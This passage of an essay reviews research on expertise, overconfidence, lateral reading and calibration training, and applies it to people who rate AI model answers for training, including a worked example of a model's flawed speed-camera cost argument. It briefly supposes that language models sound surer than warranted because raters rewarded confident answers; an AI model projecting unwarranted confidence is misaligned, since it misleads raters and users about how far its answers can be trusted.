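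Later studies disagree. In one, people learned made-up facts about cooking or American football, and prior knowledge was again associated with less accurate judgements. Another, on baseball, found no difference. Serra and Shanks had students rank ten subjects by how well they knew them, study facts from each, and predict which facts they would remember. Students were most overconfident in the subjects they knew best, and warning them about this didn't help. But in every subject, they were about equally good at telling which facts they would remember and which they would forget. Familiarity with a subject therefore worsened their calibration but left their metacognitive sensitivity roughly unchanged. These students were predicting their own memory, which is quite different from a specialist judging a difficult answer.

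Merely feeling like an expert can also lead people to claim knowledge they don't have. In 2015 Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning asked people how well they knew various personal finance terms, some of which, such as "annualized credit", the researchers had made up. People who thought they knew a lot about finance claimed more knowledge of the made-up terms. In another experiment, the researchers gave some participants an easy geography quiz and others a hard one. Those who took the easy quiz felt more knowledgeable afterwards and claimed to know more places that don't exist.

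Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, distinguished actual expertise from the feeling of expertise. Overclaiming, or claiming knowledge one doesn't have, was less likely among people who knew more and more likely among those who merely thought they did. Actual knowledge gave the most protection to people who also thought of themselves as experts. A short course could easily make raters overclaim more, since it may raise their confidence faster than their knowledge.

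Experts can also overestimate how well they understand things they learned long ago. In 2016, Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they could explain topics from the subject they had studied at university. People rated themselves lower after writing the explanations. Fisher and Keil concluded that people remember having understood something and don't realise how much detail they have since forgotten. This is a good reason to be careful with a specialist who last worked on a topic ten years ago and feels sure that a model's account of it is right.

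Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, compared experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were more confident than non-experts when they were right, but also at least as confident as non-experts when they were wrong. Han and Dunning concluded that expertise "conceals awareness of what one does not know" (quoted in Barksdale, *The Overconfidence Game*).

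Experts were still less overconfident overall, but this may be because they found the questions easier. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and less so on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. Once Han and Dunning allowed for difficulty, the experts were more overconfident than ordinary citizens, according to KevinMD's *Trust me, I'm an expert* (2024), an article about experts' mistakes during the COVID-19 pandemic. An expert's confidence is therefore least useful on questions that are hard even for experts, where a developer would most like to rely on it.

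Researchers have probably studied self-assessment more closely in doctors than in any other experts. In the reviews that Fraundorf and colleagues summarise, doctors' self-assessments predicted their measured performance only weakly to moderately, and health workers and students judged their clinical skills even less accurately than their factual knowledge. The errors were often overestimates. One likely cause is a lack of feedback, since a misdiagnosed patient may recover anyway or go to a different doctor. Raters who never find out which answers were right also lack this feedback.

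The same review also describes more encouraging work by Kevin Eva and Glenn Regehr, who let people skip test questions that were outside their knowledge. The test-takers tended to skip the ones they would have got wrong. People who can't say how good they are overall may still recognise a particular question as beyond them. But according to Fraundorf and colleagues, people sometimes don't ask for help even when their confidence is low, perhaps because asking takes time or makes them look bad.

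### Knowledge and habit

The best evidence for a separate monitoring habit comes from students who started with similar knowledge. In *Self-Explanations*, Chi, Bassok and colleagues had eight people with no university physics study Newton's laws from a textbook. The students had to answer basic questions correctly before studying three worked examples while thinking aloud. They then solved 19 problems, and the researchers divided them into the four who did best, averaging 82%, and the four who did worst, averaging 46%.

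Before they saw the examples, both groups could state 5.5 of the 12 components into which the researchers had divided Newton's laws. But the better students said they didn't understand something an average of 9.3 times per example, compared with 1.1 times for the weaker students.

One example concerned a block hanging from three strings that met in a knot. The textbook told students to "consider the knot" to be the body, without explaining why. This step is critical because the forces balance at the knot, and the rest of the solution depends on it. Three of the four better students said they didn't understand the step, while none of the weaker students said this. The better students also asked more specific questions, which are easier to answer, such as why a force had to change. A weaker student might ask, "Well, what should you do here?" The better students worked out an explanation after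 85% of their remarks about not understanding. By the end of the examples, they had learned an average of three more components of the laws, compared with 0.25 for the weaker students.

VanLehn and Jones reanalysed the data and concluded that explaining an example to oneself exposes the gaps in one's understanding. Students who read a step and move on never find out that they couldn't have justified it. A rater can try to explain why each step in a model's answer follows from the previous one, and treat a failure to do so as a warning.

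But a study of eight students can't show that the habit works independently of knowledge. The researchers grouped the students by their final scores, so whatever else made some of them better at physics could also have made them notice more. They had chosen students with a range of college grades, whose high-school physics results also varied. Stating a law is also a weak test of understanding it. A student who understood forces slightly better would find it odder that a textbook treats a knot as a body, and so would be more likely to object.

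Bielaczyc, Pirolli and Brown (1995) tested more directly whether such strategies improve learning, with 24 university students who had never programmed. They identified the strategies that successful students used to explain material to themselves and keep track of their understanding, and taught these to some of the students during a series of programming lessons. The others had similar sessions without explicit training in the strategies. The trained group used the strategies more and improved more at programming.

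However, all of these students worked from lessons that contained what they needed to know, so they could fill the gaps they noticed. A rater who notices a gap in an explanation of a drug trial may have only the model's answer and a published summary. The habit would help them notice that something is missing, but not judge whether the answer is right.

How much a person knows can't fully explain good monitoring either. In *Why metacognition matters in politically contested domains*, Fischer and Fleming describe a survey in which members of the public had a good sense of what they did and didn't know about general science, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, but their confidence didn't track their knowledge of climate change. Later work suggests that they were too unsure of things they had right, rather than too sure of things they had wrong. The same non-experts can monitor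 themselves well in one subject and badly in another, and Fischer and Fleming suspect that misinformation is part of the reason.

Knowledge seems to account for most of experts' advantage in judging particular pieces of work. Physicists group problems by laws that novices can't apply, and low scorers in logic saw their mistakes once they had learned the logic. Three narrower habits look separable from this knowledge: explaining each step, turning vague confusion into a specific question, and leaving alone what one can't judge. Alan Schoenfeld's comparisons of mathematicians with students, and Stanford researchers' comparisons of fact-checkers with historians, also suggest that such habits matter. Neither the knowledge nor the habits seem to protect experts from overrating what they know.

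Researchers cannot yet measure how much of experts' advantage in monitoring their own thinking comes from knowing the subject and how much comes from habits. In most of these studies the experts were also more accurate, which by itself makes their monitoring look better. To separate the two, researchers would need to correct for accuracy, teach the same habits to people with different levels of subject knowledge, and then have them judge answers without a lesson they could use to fill gaps in what they know.

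## Planning: deciding what to check before judging

People can know everything a problem requires and still fail because they start in the wrong direction and never reconsider. Alan Schoenfeld's 1992 review, *Learning to think mathematically*, describes his collection of more than a hundred videotapes of high-school and college students working on unfamiliar mathematics problems. In roughly 60% of the attempts, the students read the problem, quickly chose an approach and stuck to it whatever happened, so they had no chance of solving the problem if that approach was wrong.

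### Twenty minutes on the wrong calculation

One of the problems, from the lecture slides *Learning to Think Mathematically*, is to find which three points on a circle form the triangle with the largest area, and to explain why. Two students correctly guessed that the triangle has three equal sides. They then spent twenty minutes calculating its area. When Schoenfeld asked them how knowing the area would help, they couldn't say.

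It wouldn't have helped, because the area of one triangle doesn't show that every other triangle is smaller. A short argument can show this using little more than the formula for the area of a triangle, which the students almost certainly knew. If two corners stay fixed and the third slides around the circle, the area is greatest when the third corner is as far as possible from the line joining the other two, and the two sides that meet at the third corner are then equal. So a triangle with two unequal sides is never the largest, which leaves only the one with three equal sides.

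Schoenfeld plotted such attempts on timelines that show how long people spent reading, analysing, exploring, planning, carrying out a solution and verifying it. A typical pair of students read briefly and then followed one approach for the rest of the twenty minutes. A mathematics lecturer working on a difficult two-part problem spent more than half of his time making sense of it. He didn't start on a solution until he was sure he was heading in the right direction, and he kept commenting on how he was doing. At one point he said he didn't know where to start, and then analysed the problem for two minutes.

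The lecturer initially remembered fewer of the relevant facts and procedures than most of the students did. He also had plenty of bad ideas, but he dropped them early. He solved the problem, and the vast majority of the students did not. The comparison is therefore more informative about planning than the studies of physicists, who knew far more physics than the novices did. But it is a single case, though Schoenfeld considers it fairly typical. Also, a mathematician who has forgotten some geometry still knows from years of experience which approaches tend to work.

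Schoenfeld's problem-solving course taught students to stop and assess what they were doing. For about a third of the class time, they worked in groups of three or four while he walked around the room. He could ask any group at any time what exactly they were doing, why they were doing it, and how it would help them. At first the students had no answers. When they realised that he would keep asking, they began to discuss their answers in advance, and after most of a semester they did so out of habit.

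After the course, students stuck to their first idea no matter what in fewer than 20% of attempts, and they solved more problems. One pair started from an unfounded assumption, noticed after a few minutes and tried something else. Their second idea was also bad and led to eight and a half minutes of complicated calculation. Then one of them said they weren't getting anywhere and should start again. They did, and soon found a solution.

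Schoenfeld grants that solving such problems depends largely on luck and prior knowledge. Stopping gave this pair a chance to use mathematics they already knew. He also compared students before and after his own course, which had goals besides planning, so some of their extra success may have come from practice or from learning new mathematics. The fall from 60% to under 20% is better evidence that people can learn to stop than that stopping made them better at mathematics.

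Advice to schoolteachers now includes similar methods. Marzano Research's *Assist students in monitoring and reflecting on the problem-solving process* (2022) recommends that pupils aged roughly 9 to 14 use a list of questions to ask themselves and a list of steps when solving a problem, and rates the evidence for this as strong.

Schoenfeld distinguishes between people who overlook an approach that would have worked and people who don't know it exists. His three questions help those who have overlooked something. For example, a rater who has spent ten minutes admiring how clearly an answer is written may realise, when asked how this helps, that clarity has little to do with whether the answer is right. But the rater also needs to know a better way to judge the answer.

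### What fact-checkers do first

Professional fact-checkers regularly judge claims about subjects they have never studied, so their habits may suit raters better than a mathematician's. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched ten fact-checkers, ten historians with PhDs and 25 first-year Stanford students evaluate live websites while thinking aloud. Participants could click on anything and search the internet as they normally would.

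In one task they compared articles about bullying on the websites of two American organisations. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main professional body for children's doctors, with 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians has between 200 and 500 members, and split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. In another task they judged an article arguing that higher minimum wages would raise food prices and cost jobs. The site described its parent organisation as a nonprofit that sponsors nonpartisan research, but a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels had created both the site and the organisation.

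| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for judging the College's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Average time before leaving the College's first page, among those who left | 32 seconds | 88 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Score for judging the minimum-wage site, before any hint (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Found the public relations firm, with a hint if necessary | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 25 |

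The fact-checkers practised what Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. They left a page almost at once, opened new browser tabs to see what others had written about its source, and only then came back to read it. One of them spent eight seconds on the College's page before typing its name into Google. He read on Wikipedia why the College had broken away, in an entry that also cited reports by a newspaper and civil rights groups. He returned to the article after a minute and twenty seconds. It advised schools not to single out any group in their programmes against bullying, and he now recognised that this referred to gay pupils, among others. He said he would never have known this from the article alone.

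Most of the historians and students read the page itself more closely. Seven of the ten historians commented on the references at the bottom, and several took them as a sign that the site was trustworthy. Students liked the headings, the bullet points and the lack of advertisements, and 60% of them picked the College as the more reliable of the two organisations. A chatbot's answer may well have headings, bullet points and references whether it is right or wrong.

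The historians were no less educated than the fact-checkers, and neither group consisted of doctors or economists. The fact-checkers did better largely because they decided what to find out before they started reading, but they also had specialist knowledge of their own. One historian tried to look up the minimum-wage site, but she typed its name as separate words without quotation marks, and every result on the first page came from the organisation she was trying to investigate. She gave up and went back to reading the site's own research.

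The scoring also favoured lateral reading. In the minimum-wage task, participants earned full marks for discovering the public relations firm and none for working out whether higher wages would reduce employment. Knowing that a source is untrustworthy may be enough for a reader choosing what to read, but a rater has to decide whether a particular claim is true, which it can be even if a lobbyist wrote it.

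### Trials of lateral reading

Several trials have taught lateral reading to people who are not fact-checkers. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) studied government classes in an American school district, where teachers gave 271 students six one-hour lessons over three months while 228 others had their usual classes. The students who took the lessons improved significantly more at judging whether online material was credible. They did twice as well as before but still earned only half the possible points, according to *It doesn’t take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022).

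*Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) reports on a course in lateral reading at an American public university. Four instructors each taught some classes with the course and some without it. The 136 students who took the course learned to look for trusted coverage of a claim, trace a picture or quotation to its original, and investigate the source, and then practised on material about immigration. When tested about two weeks after the last lesson, they were more likely than the 94 other students to leave the page and reach the right verdict, though some still never left the page. The same researchers taught a similar course in Canadian schools and compared 316 pupils who took it with 287 in matched classes. *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*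 reports that the pupils who took the course came to prefer lateral reading and used it more.

*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies, with 17,120 participants, of courses that taught people to assess sources. The courses raised scores by an average of 0.42 standard deviations. Lateral reading had the largest average effect of the four methods compared, at 0.55. Across all four methods, the courses improved how people searched (0.51) more than how well they judged whether a source was credible (0.29). The average person who took a course searched better than about 69% of those who hadn't, but judged credibility better than only about 61%. People seem to learn the procedure more easily than they learn to draw the right conclusion from it.

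The results also varied so much that Fendt and colleagues estimate a new study of this kind could find anything from a small negative effect (−0.33) to a very large positive one (1.17). University graduates gained the most, 0.78 on average, but that figure comes from only six results. People whose highest qualification was the one needed to enter university gained 0.20. Fendt and colleagues suggest that prior knowledge may partly explain the difference, but graduates may also have more practice at reading difficult texts.

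There is less evidence that the gains last. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* reports a randomised trial with a representative sample of 2,666 adults in Germany. One group learned to use lateral reading to judge whether a news outlet was trustworthy, and another learned to search for evidence about a specific claim. Both groups became slightly better at telling good information from bad, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Two weeks later every group had improved, including the one that had learned neither method, and the groups no longer differed detectably.

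Training this short may not be enough. Schoenfeld needed most of a semester to make his questions habitual, and Fendt and colleagues found that the effect of courses in lateral reading was about 0.10 standard deviations larger for every extra 100 minutes. A developer could also remind its raters of the method every day, which isn't possible with the German public.

### Checking an AI's answer

These trials used news and websites, so we can only guess how well the method would work on AI answers. It certainly needs some changes. Lateral reading starts with the author's reputation, but when a rater evaluates one model, every answer has the same author, so relying on reputation would give every answer the same verdict. The rater has to investigate the individual claims instead.

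The rater starts by splitting the answer into claims and deciding which matter most. One way to decide is to ask how much of the answer would still hold if a claim were false. The rater then chooses how to check each important claim, such as by looking up a figure in an official record, repeating a calculation, or finding out what a cited study reported.

For example, a town council might ask a model whether its speed cameras are worth the money. The model gives this answer, in which all the figures are invented:

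> The town put cameras at the 20 junctions that had the most crashes in 2024. Crashes at these junctions fell from 200 that year to 140 in 2025. Studies show that drivers slow down near cameras. Each camera costs £25,000 a year, so the town paid about £8,300 for each crash prevented. This is good value, and the town should buy more.

| Claim | What happens if it is false | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes fell from 200 to 140. | The argument collapses. | Police records |
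| Each camera costs £25,000 a year. | The cost per crash changes in proportion. | The council's accounts |
| The cost per crash is about £8,300. | The answer may no longer be good value. | 20 × £25,000 ÷ 60 |
| Drivers slow down near cameras. | Little changes, because the argument relies on the crash figures. | A search for the studies |

A rater who works through this list finds that the figures match the records and the calculation is correct. Only the claim about drivers is hard to check, because the answer doesn't name the studies. The rater can search for studies themselves, but then they have to judge which ones are relevant and sound, and a search can strengthen a false belief. They can also ask the model for a reference, but the study it names may not exist or may not support the claim. The rater can reasonably move on because not much depends on this claim, though they would have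 been stuck if the whole answer had rested on it.

But the answer is badly wrong. The council chose these junctions because they had a bad year in 2024. Some of that was probably bad luck, so crashes would probably have fallen in 2025 even without cameras, through regression to the mean. If the same junctions had averaged 150 crashes a year over the previous five years, a fair guess is that the cameras prevented about 10 crashes rather than 60. That would be £50,000 per crash prevented, six times the model's figure.

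The mistake is an unstated assumption, so it isn't in the table. The words "each crash prevented" assume that without cameras there would have been 200 crashes again. A good planner can find assumptions like this by asking, at every "so" or "therefore", what else would have to be true. Once the rater has written down "without cameras there would have been 200 crashes in 2025", they might well think to look at earlier years, and neither step requires a course in statistics.

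But the rater has to decide that the hidden assumption is worth investigating. Suppose they have 20 minutes. They can check the crash figures and the cost of the cameras, which takes ten minutes each, or spend all 20 on the assumption. If each figure has a 5% chance of being wrong, checking both gives the rater just under a 10% chance of finding a mistake. If the assumption has a 40% chance of being wrong, investigating it is about four times as likely to find one. A statistician, who knows that simple before-and-after comparisons often mislead, would put the chance at about 40%. A rater who has never heard of this might put it at 2% and check the figures instead, which is sensible given what they know but misses the error in the assumption.

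### Do general thinking skills transfer?

The cognitive psychologist Daniel Willingham argued in 2007 that critical thinking is not a skill people can learn once and apply to any subject. A teacher can tell students to look at an issue from several perspectives, but a student who knows little about the issue won't be able to think of any. Willingham accepts that such reminders are useful and can be learned, but argues that people need subject knowledge to carry them out.

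André Tricot and John Sweller went further in 2014, arguing that humans have evolved to pick up general strategies, such as working backwards from a goal, without being taught. In their view, schools should therefore teach knowledge of particular subjects, which people don't pick up by themselves. Studies of chess, which Schoenfeld also discusses, are among the best evidence for this view. After a brief look at a typical mid-game position, chess masters could rebuild it almost perfectly, while novices did poorly. When the pieces were placed at random, the masters did no better than the novices. The masters had learned to recognise something like 50,000 arrangements of pieces, rather than having better memories in general.

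Schoenfeld's course doesn't refute this view, since his students already knew the mathematics. He also reports a study in which Frank Lester, Joe Garofalo and Diana Kroll spent 16 hours over 12 weeks teaching two classes of twelve- and thirteen-year-olds to monitor their own problem-solving. They concluded that such teaching works best within a particular subject. The teacher also had difficulty keeping this teaching up when pupils were struggling with the basic mathematics.

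The best evidence on the other side is a 2015 meta-analysis of attempts to teach critical thinking, by Philip Abrami and colleagues. They combined 341 results from studies that measured critical thinking with standardised tests. Teaching raised scores by an average of 0.30 standard deviations, and it worked at all levels of education and in all the disciplines they examined. Discussion, realistic problems and mentoring all helped.

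Abrami's result is hard to reconcile with the claim that teaching general skills achieves nothing. But standardised tests of critical thinking typically use short passages on everyday subjects and supply most of the facts people need, so that specialist knowledge won't affect the scores. The result is therefore good evidence that people can learn to reason better about subjects they understand. Raters will often have to judge outputs on subjects they don't understand, which is the situation Willingham's objection concerns.

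Lateral reading shows that the objection does not always hold. Fact-checkers with no medical training judged two medical organisations correctly by looking up what better-informed people had written about them, and the same approach works for many other subjects. However, Fendt and colleagues point out that lateral reading takes a lot of knowledge, particularly about how to search. It is perhaps better to think of it as a small subject of its own that is useful almost everywhere.

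A planning course for raters could teach more knowledge of this kind, such as which official records exist and which mistakes are common in arguments. One lesson on before-and-after comparisons would probably help the rater of the speed-camera answer more than advice to think critically. Checklists like the one for the drug trial can also help, but someone who knows the subject has to write them, and a rater who moves on to a tax memorandum needs a different one.

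## Monitoring: knowing when one's own judgment is unreliable

A rater who has checked everything on their list still has to decide how much to trust their verdict. People can't observe the reliability of their own judgement directly, so they infer it from cues, such as how easily an answer came to mind. These cues are often useful, but some make people feel sure whether or not they are right.

### What makes people feel sure

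Text that is easy to read seems more likely to be true. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often.

Familiarity can also make people overestimate what they know. In 1992 Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter showed people arithmetic problems and gave them less than a second to choose between recalling the answer and working it out. People who had often seen the same two numbers together tended to choose recall, even when the sign between the numbers was new and so they had never solved that problem. They mistook recognising the numbers for knowing the answer. Similarly, a rater who has seen the term "confidence interval" in fifty answers can easily believe they understand it when they only recognise it.

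In 2012 Asher Koriat proposed that people bring several considerations to mind and become more confident the more of them agree. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, compare this to estimating a language model's confidence by asking it the same question many times and seeing how often it gives the same answer. Agreement usually suggests that an answer is right, but people with similar backgrounds also share misconceptions. Many people think Sydney is the capital of Australia, perhaps because most of what they know about Australia involves Sydney. On questions that most people got wrong, Koriat found that those who gave the popular wrong answer were more confident than the minority who were right.

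This is a problem for UK AISI's proposal to give confident verdicts more weight in training. In the earlier example, where 70 of 100 raters shared a misconception, the reward model scored the wrong answer about 0.85 higher than the right one. Weighting verdicts in proportion to confidence would widen that gap to ln(56/18), or about 1.1, if those 70 raters were 80% confident and the other 30 were 60% confident.

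When people write for themselves, good prose is some evidence of competence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) points out that a novice's essay usually reads like one, but a novice with an AI can hand in work that looks like an expert's. A model can write equally clearly whether it is right or wrong. It uses familiar phrases, and when it explains a wrong answer it gives reasons that fit that answer, so the explanation seems coherent. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) concludes that instant, fluent answers also remove the feeling of difficulty that normally makes people stop and check, especially novices.

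Steyvers and Peters note that language models seem reluctant to express uncertainty, possibly because developers trained them on the preferences of people who liked confident-sounding answers. If so, earlier raters' choices have removed a cue that could have helped later raters notice when their own judgment was unreliable.

### How length and wording change trust

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can tell from a model's explanation whether its answer is right. Each of the 301 participants, all in the United States, saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some saw multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o.

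In the first experiment, the models explained their answers in their usual style. People gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 59% or 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities, which the participants couldn't see, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. If the impressions follow bell curves, these figures correspond to a d′ of about 0.3 for the people and about 1 for the models. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but little of it reached the reader. On the multiple-choice questions, people also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

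The second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. Each one opened with a statement that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and was written in a long version, a short version, or one that gave no reasons. For GPT-3.5, the typical long explanation had 115 words, the typical short one had 34, and those without reasons had about nine.

People trusted an answer more when the model sounded surer and when its explanation was longer, but longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their success rate in comparing a right answer with a wrong one was 54% with long explanations and 57% with no reasons, a difference that could easily be chance. Both rates are low partly because how sure the model sounded was unrelated to whether the answer was right, so people who took "I am sure" seriously were often misled. This affected all three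 explanation lengths, so it doesn't explain why long explanations failed to help.

Steyvers and colleagues then selected the responses whose wording matched the model's internal probability. With these responses, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. They could tell from the wording that an answer was doubtful, but lacked the knowledge to find a better one.

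The study used models much weaker than today's, and people judged the explanations without the planned checking a careful rater would do. It is best read as a measure of first impressions, which matter most when a rater has no other evidence. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* describes work by Heliodoro Tejeda and colleagues in which people relied most on an AI when it was confident and they were not.

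### Training people to state the right confidence

The simplest way to train people to monitor their own judgment is to let them compare their confidence with their results. In 1980 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had people make 200 judgements in each of 11 sessions and state how likely each was to be right. After every session, they received detailed feedback on how their stated probabilities compared with their accuracy. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all the gain came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions gave the same result. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

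This sudden gain suggests that people learned something simple, such as "I am too confident". Suppose a rater reports 95% confidence in half of their verdicts, of which 80% are right, and 75% confidence in the other half, of which 60% are right. After seeing these figures, they subtract 15 points and report 80% and 60% instead. Their Brier score improves from 0.22 to 0.20 and their calibration is now perfect. But they still sort the same verdicts into the same two groups, so they are no better at telling which ones are wrong.

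A developer who has the rater's record can subtract the 15 points without training anybody, so calibration training is most useful when raters must act on their own confidence, for example to decide which cases to pass on. It can also help people who are underconfident. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, people predicted their scores on a memory task and learned after each practice trial whether they had guessed too high or too low. The feedback reduced their underconfidence but didn't remove it.

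The Good Judgment Project tested a broader course on people who forecast political and economic events in a tournament sponsored by the American intelligence community. The course took less than an hour and taught forecasters, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened, to combine different estimates, and to learn from their mistakes. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that over four years the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained forecasters. For comparison, Rater E, who knew which verdicts to doubt, scored 19% better than Rater D, who said "70%" every time.

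This is an impressive result for such a short course, and it probably involved more than lowering everyone's confidence. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that training improved both calibration and resolution in the first two years of the tournament, so forecasters also got better at distinguishing events that would happen from events that wouldn't. But forecasters could spend weeks reading about a question, so the course may have helped them find better evidence rather than better judge the quality of the evidence they had.

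The advice to start from past frequencies would suit raters. If the developer's records show that a model gets 80% of tax questions right, a rater can start at 80% and move up or down according to what they find. A rater who finds nothing they can interpret will stay at 80% on every answer. That is much better than being 95% sure because the answer reads well. The rater will be well calibrated but won't know which answers are wrong.

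### Does training improve metacognitive sensitivity?

*Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues, 2019) addressed this with a much simpler task. People saw two images, chose the brighter one, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The software adjusted the brightness so that everyone was right about 75% of the time. Participants had eight training sessions of about 25 minutes, with 270 choices in each. After every 27 choices, one group (29 people) earned points for how well their confidence matched their accuracy, while a control group (32 people) earned points for coping with harder images.

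Before and after training, everyone also took a memory test in which they chose which of two images they had seen earlier. The group that received feedback on confidence became better calibrated on both the brightness task and the memory test, though nobody had trained on memory. The control group's calibration got slightly worse. Carpenter and colleagues concluded that people can learn a general ability to judge their own performance.

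The study treated the four confidence ratings as probabilities of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and scored each choice as one minus its Brier score, so that higher was better. Someone who is right 75% of the time scores 0.64 on average if they always answer "2", and 0.81 if they always answer "3". A rater who switched from "2" to "3" would seem to have learned a lot about their own performance, but would still have no idea which choices were wrong. The trained group's confidence did rise sharply in the first training session.

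Metacognitive efficiency also improved on the brightness task. A simple rise in confidence alone shouldn't produce this gain, since Carpenter and colleagues simulated one and found that it would have lowered efficiency. Their data were inconclusive on whether the gain carried over to memory. Efficiency on the memory test was already high before training, which left less room for improvement.

Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, doubted that even the gain on the brightness task came from training. They noticed that people couldn't earn points for their confidence in the session before training, so the points may have changed how they used the scale. The meaning of the scale also changed. With two options, a pure guess is right half the time, so people would naturally have rated a guess "1" in the first session. In the training sessions, the scoring rule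 made "1" mean that they were certain they had chosen wrongly. People had to move most of their ratings up, and may have found it easier to use the top of the scale consistently.

Rouy and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that efficiency had jumped between the first and second sessions. From the second session to the last, the trained group improved no more than the control group, though one would expect a larger improvement if eight sessions of practice had gradually taught people to monitor themselves. They then ran a new version of the experiment, with points in every session and a scale from 50% to 100%, and found moderate evidence that training had no effect on efficiency.

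The new version is small, though. Only 18 of the 69 people who completed the first session remained in the analysis after dropouts, technical faults and other exclusions. Rouy and colleagues compared them with Carpenter's original control group instead of recruiting a new one. They had announced in advance when they would stop recruiting, so they didn't choose the sample size to suit the result. Their criticism of the first study is stronger than their evidence that such training can never work.

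In *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, Haddara and Rahnev (2022) showed people a grid of Xs and Os for half a second and asked which letter was more common. About half the participants learned after each choice whether they had been right. One experiment had 443 people and lasted a day, and another had 75 people who made 3,500 choices over seven days. Feedback brought people's average confidence closer to their actual ability and reduced their bias towards one letter. It didn't make them better at telling the letters apart, and their confidence didn't become better at separating right choices from wrong ones. Haddara and Rahnev concluded that feedback helps people change their strategy but not their sensitivity.

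They gave feedback on people's choices, not their confidence, so their result doesn't directly contradict Carpenter's. Other studies also disagree with each other. In *Metacognitive Confidence Increases with, but Does Not Determine, Visual Perceptual Learning*, people became more accurate and more confident at a visual task with practice, but their metacognitive sensitivity did not change significantly. *Cognitive training increases sensitivity to internal uncertainty during decision-making* claims an improvement from three sessions of reproducing the direction of moving dots, with 34 people in each group.

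Training can clearly correct general over- or underconfidence, often within one session. The evidence that it improves metacognitive sensitivity is much weaker. But all of these experiments on sensitivity used briefly shown images, which people couldn't re-examine. A rater can reread an answer, try to explain each step, or attempt part of the problem, each of which gives them new evidence about how well they understand it.

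Attempting a problem seems to help people judge much more accurately how well they can solve it. Erickson and Heit (2015), in *Metacognition and confidence*, had 40 high-school students predict their scores on tests of biology, literature and mathematics. The students expected 62% on average and got 43%. After taking the tests, they lowered their estimate to 48%, though nobody had told them their results or taught them about overconfidence. Raters could likewise try to answer a question before reading the model's answer, since a fluent explanation can make a problem look easier than it is.

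### When a little learning makes things worse

A short course can also raise people's confidence faster than their competence. In 2018 Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning asked people to diagnose 60 hypothetical patients with invented diseases. The symptoms were useful but unreliable clues, and participants learned what they meant by trial and error. They were not overconfident at first, but after a few patients their confidence rose far above their accuracy. It then levelled off for a while as their accuracy slowly improved. Sanchez and Dunning traced this "beginner's bubble" to theories that people had built on a handful of cases.

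A rater who practises on ten answers about drug trials and then starts work might stop learning when their overconfidence is near its peak. If three of the ten answers contained a wrong percentage, for example, the rater may conclude that checking percentages is the way to find errors. However, Sanchez and Dunning's participants had to discover the rules for themselves. A course that explains which signs are reliable may prevent some false theories, and enough varied examples give raters a chance to see their theories fail.

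Knowing more about AI doesn't seem to help people judge how well they do with it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people use ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, they scored about three points higher than a comparison group but overestimated their own scores by about four points. The usual Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which low scorers overestimate themselves most, disappeared. Users overestimated their performance across the board, according to *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an article from Aalto University, where some of the researchers work.

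People with higher AI literacy were more confident about their own scores but judged them less accurately, and a second study of 452 people found the same. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI. Someone can know how a model predicts the next word without being able to spot a bad argument about a logic problem.

This correlation doesn't show that lessons about AI make people worse at judging themselves. Fernandes and colleagues didn't teach anyone, and they measured AI literacy with a questionnaire that asked people to rate their own abilities. People with a generally high opinion of themselves would probably overrate both their AI skills and their test scores, which would produce the same correlation.

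Studies that teach people about AI have had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that lessons in AI literacy improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. But in a 2025 experiment by Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru, high-school students who read a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails were not significantly less likely to accept its wrong suggestions on maths puzzles, and were more likely to ignore its correct ones. Like players of *Bad News*, they seem to have become more suspicious without getting better at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones.

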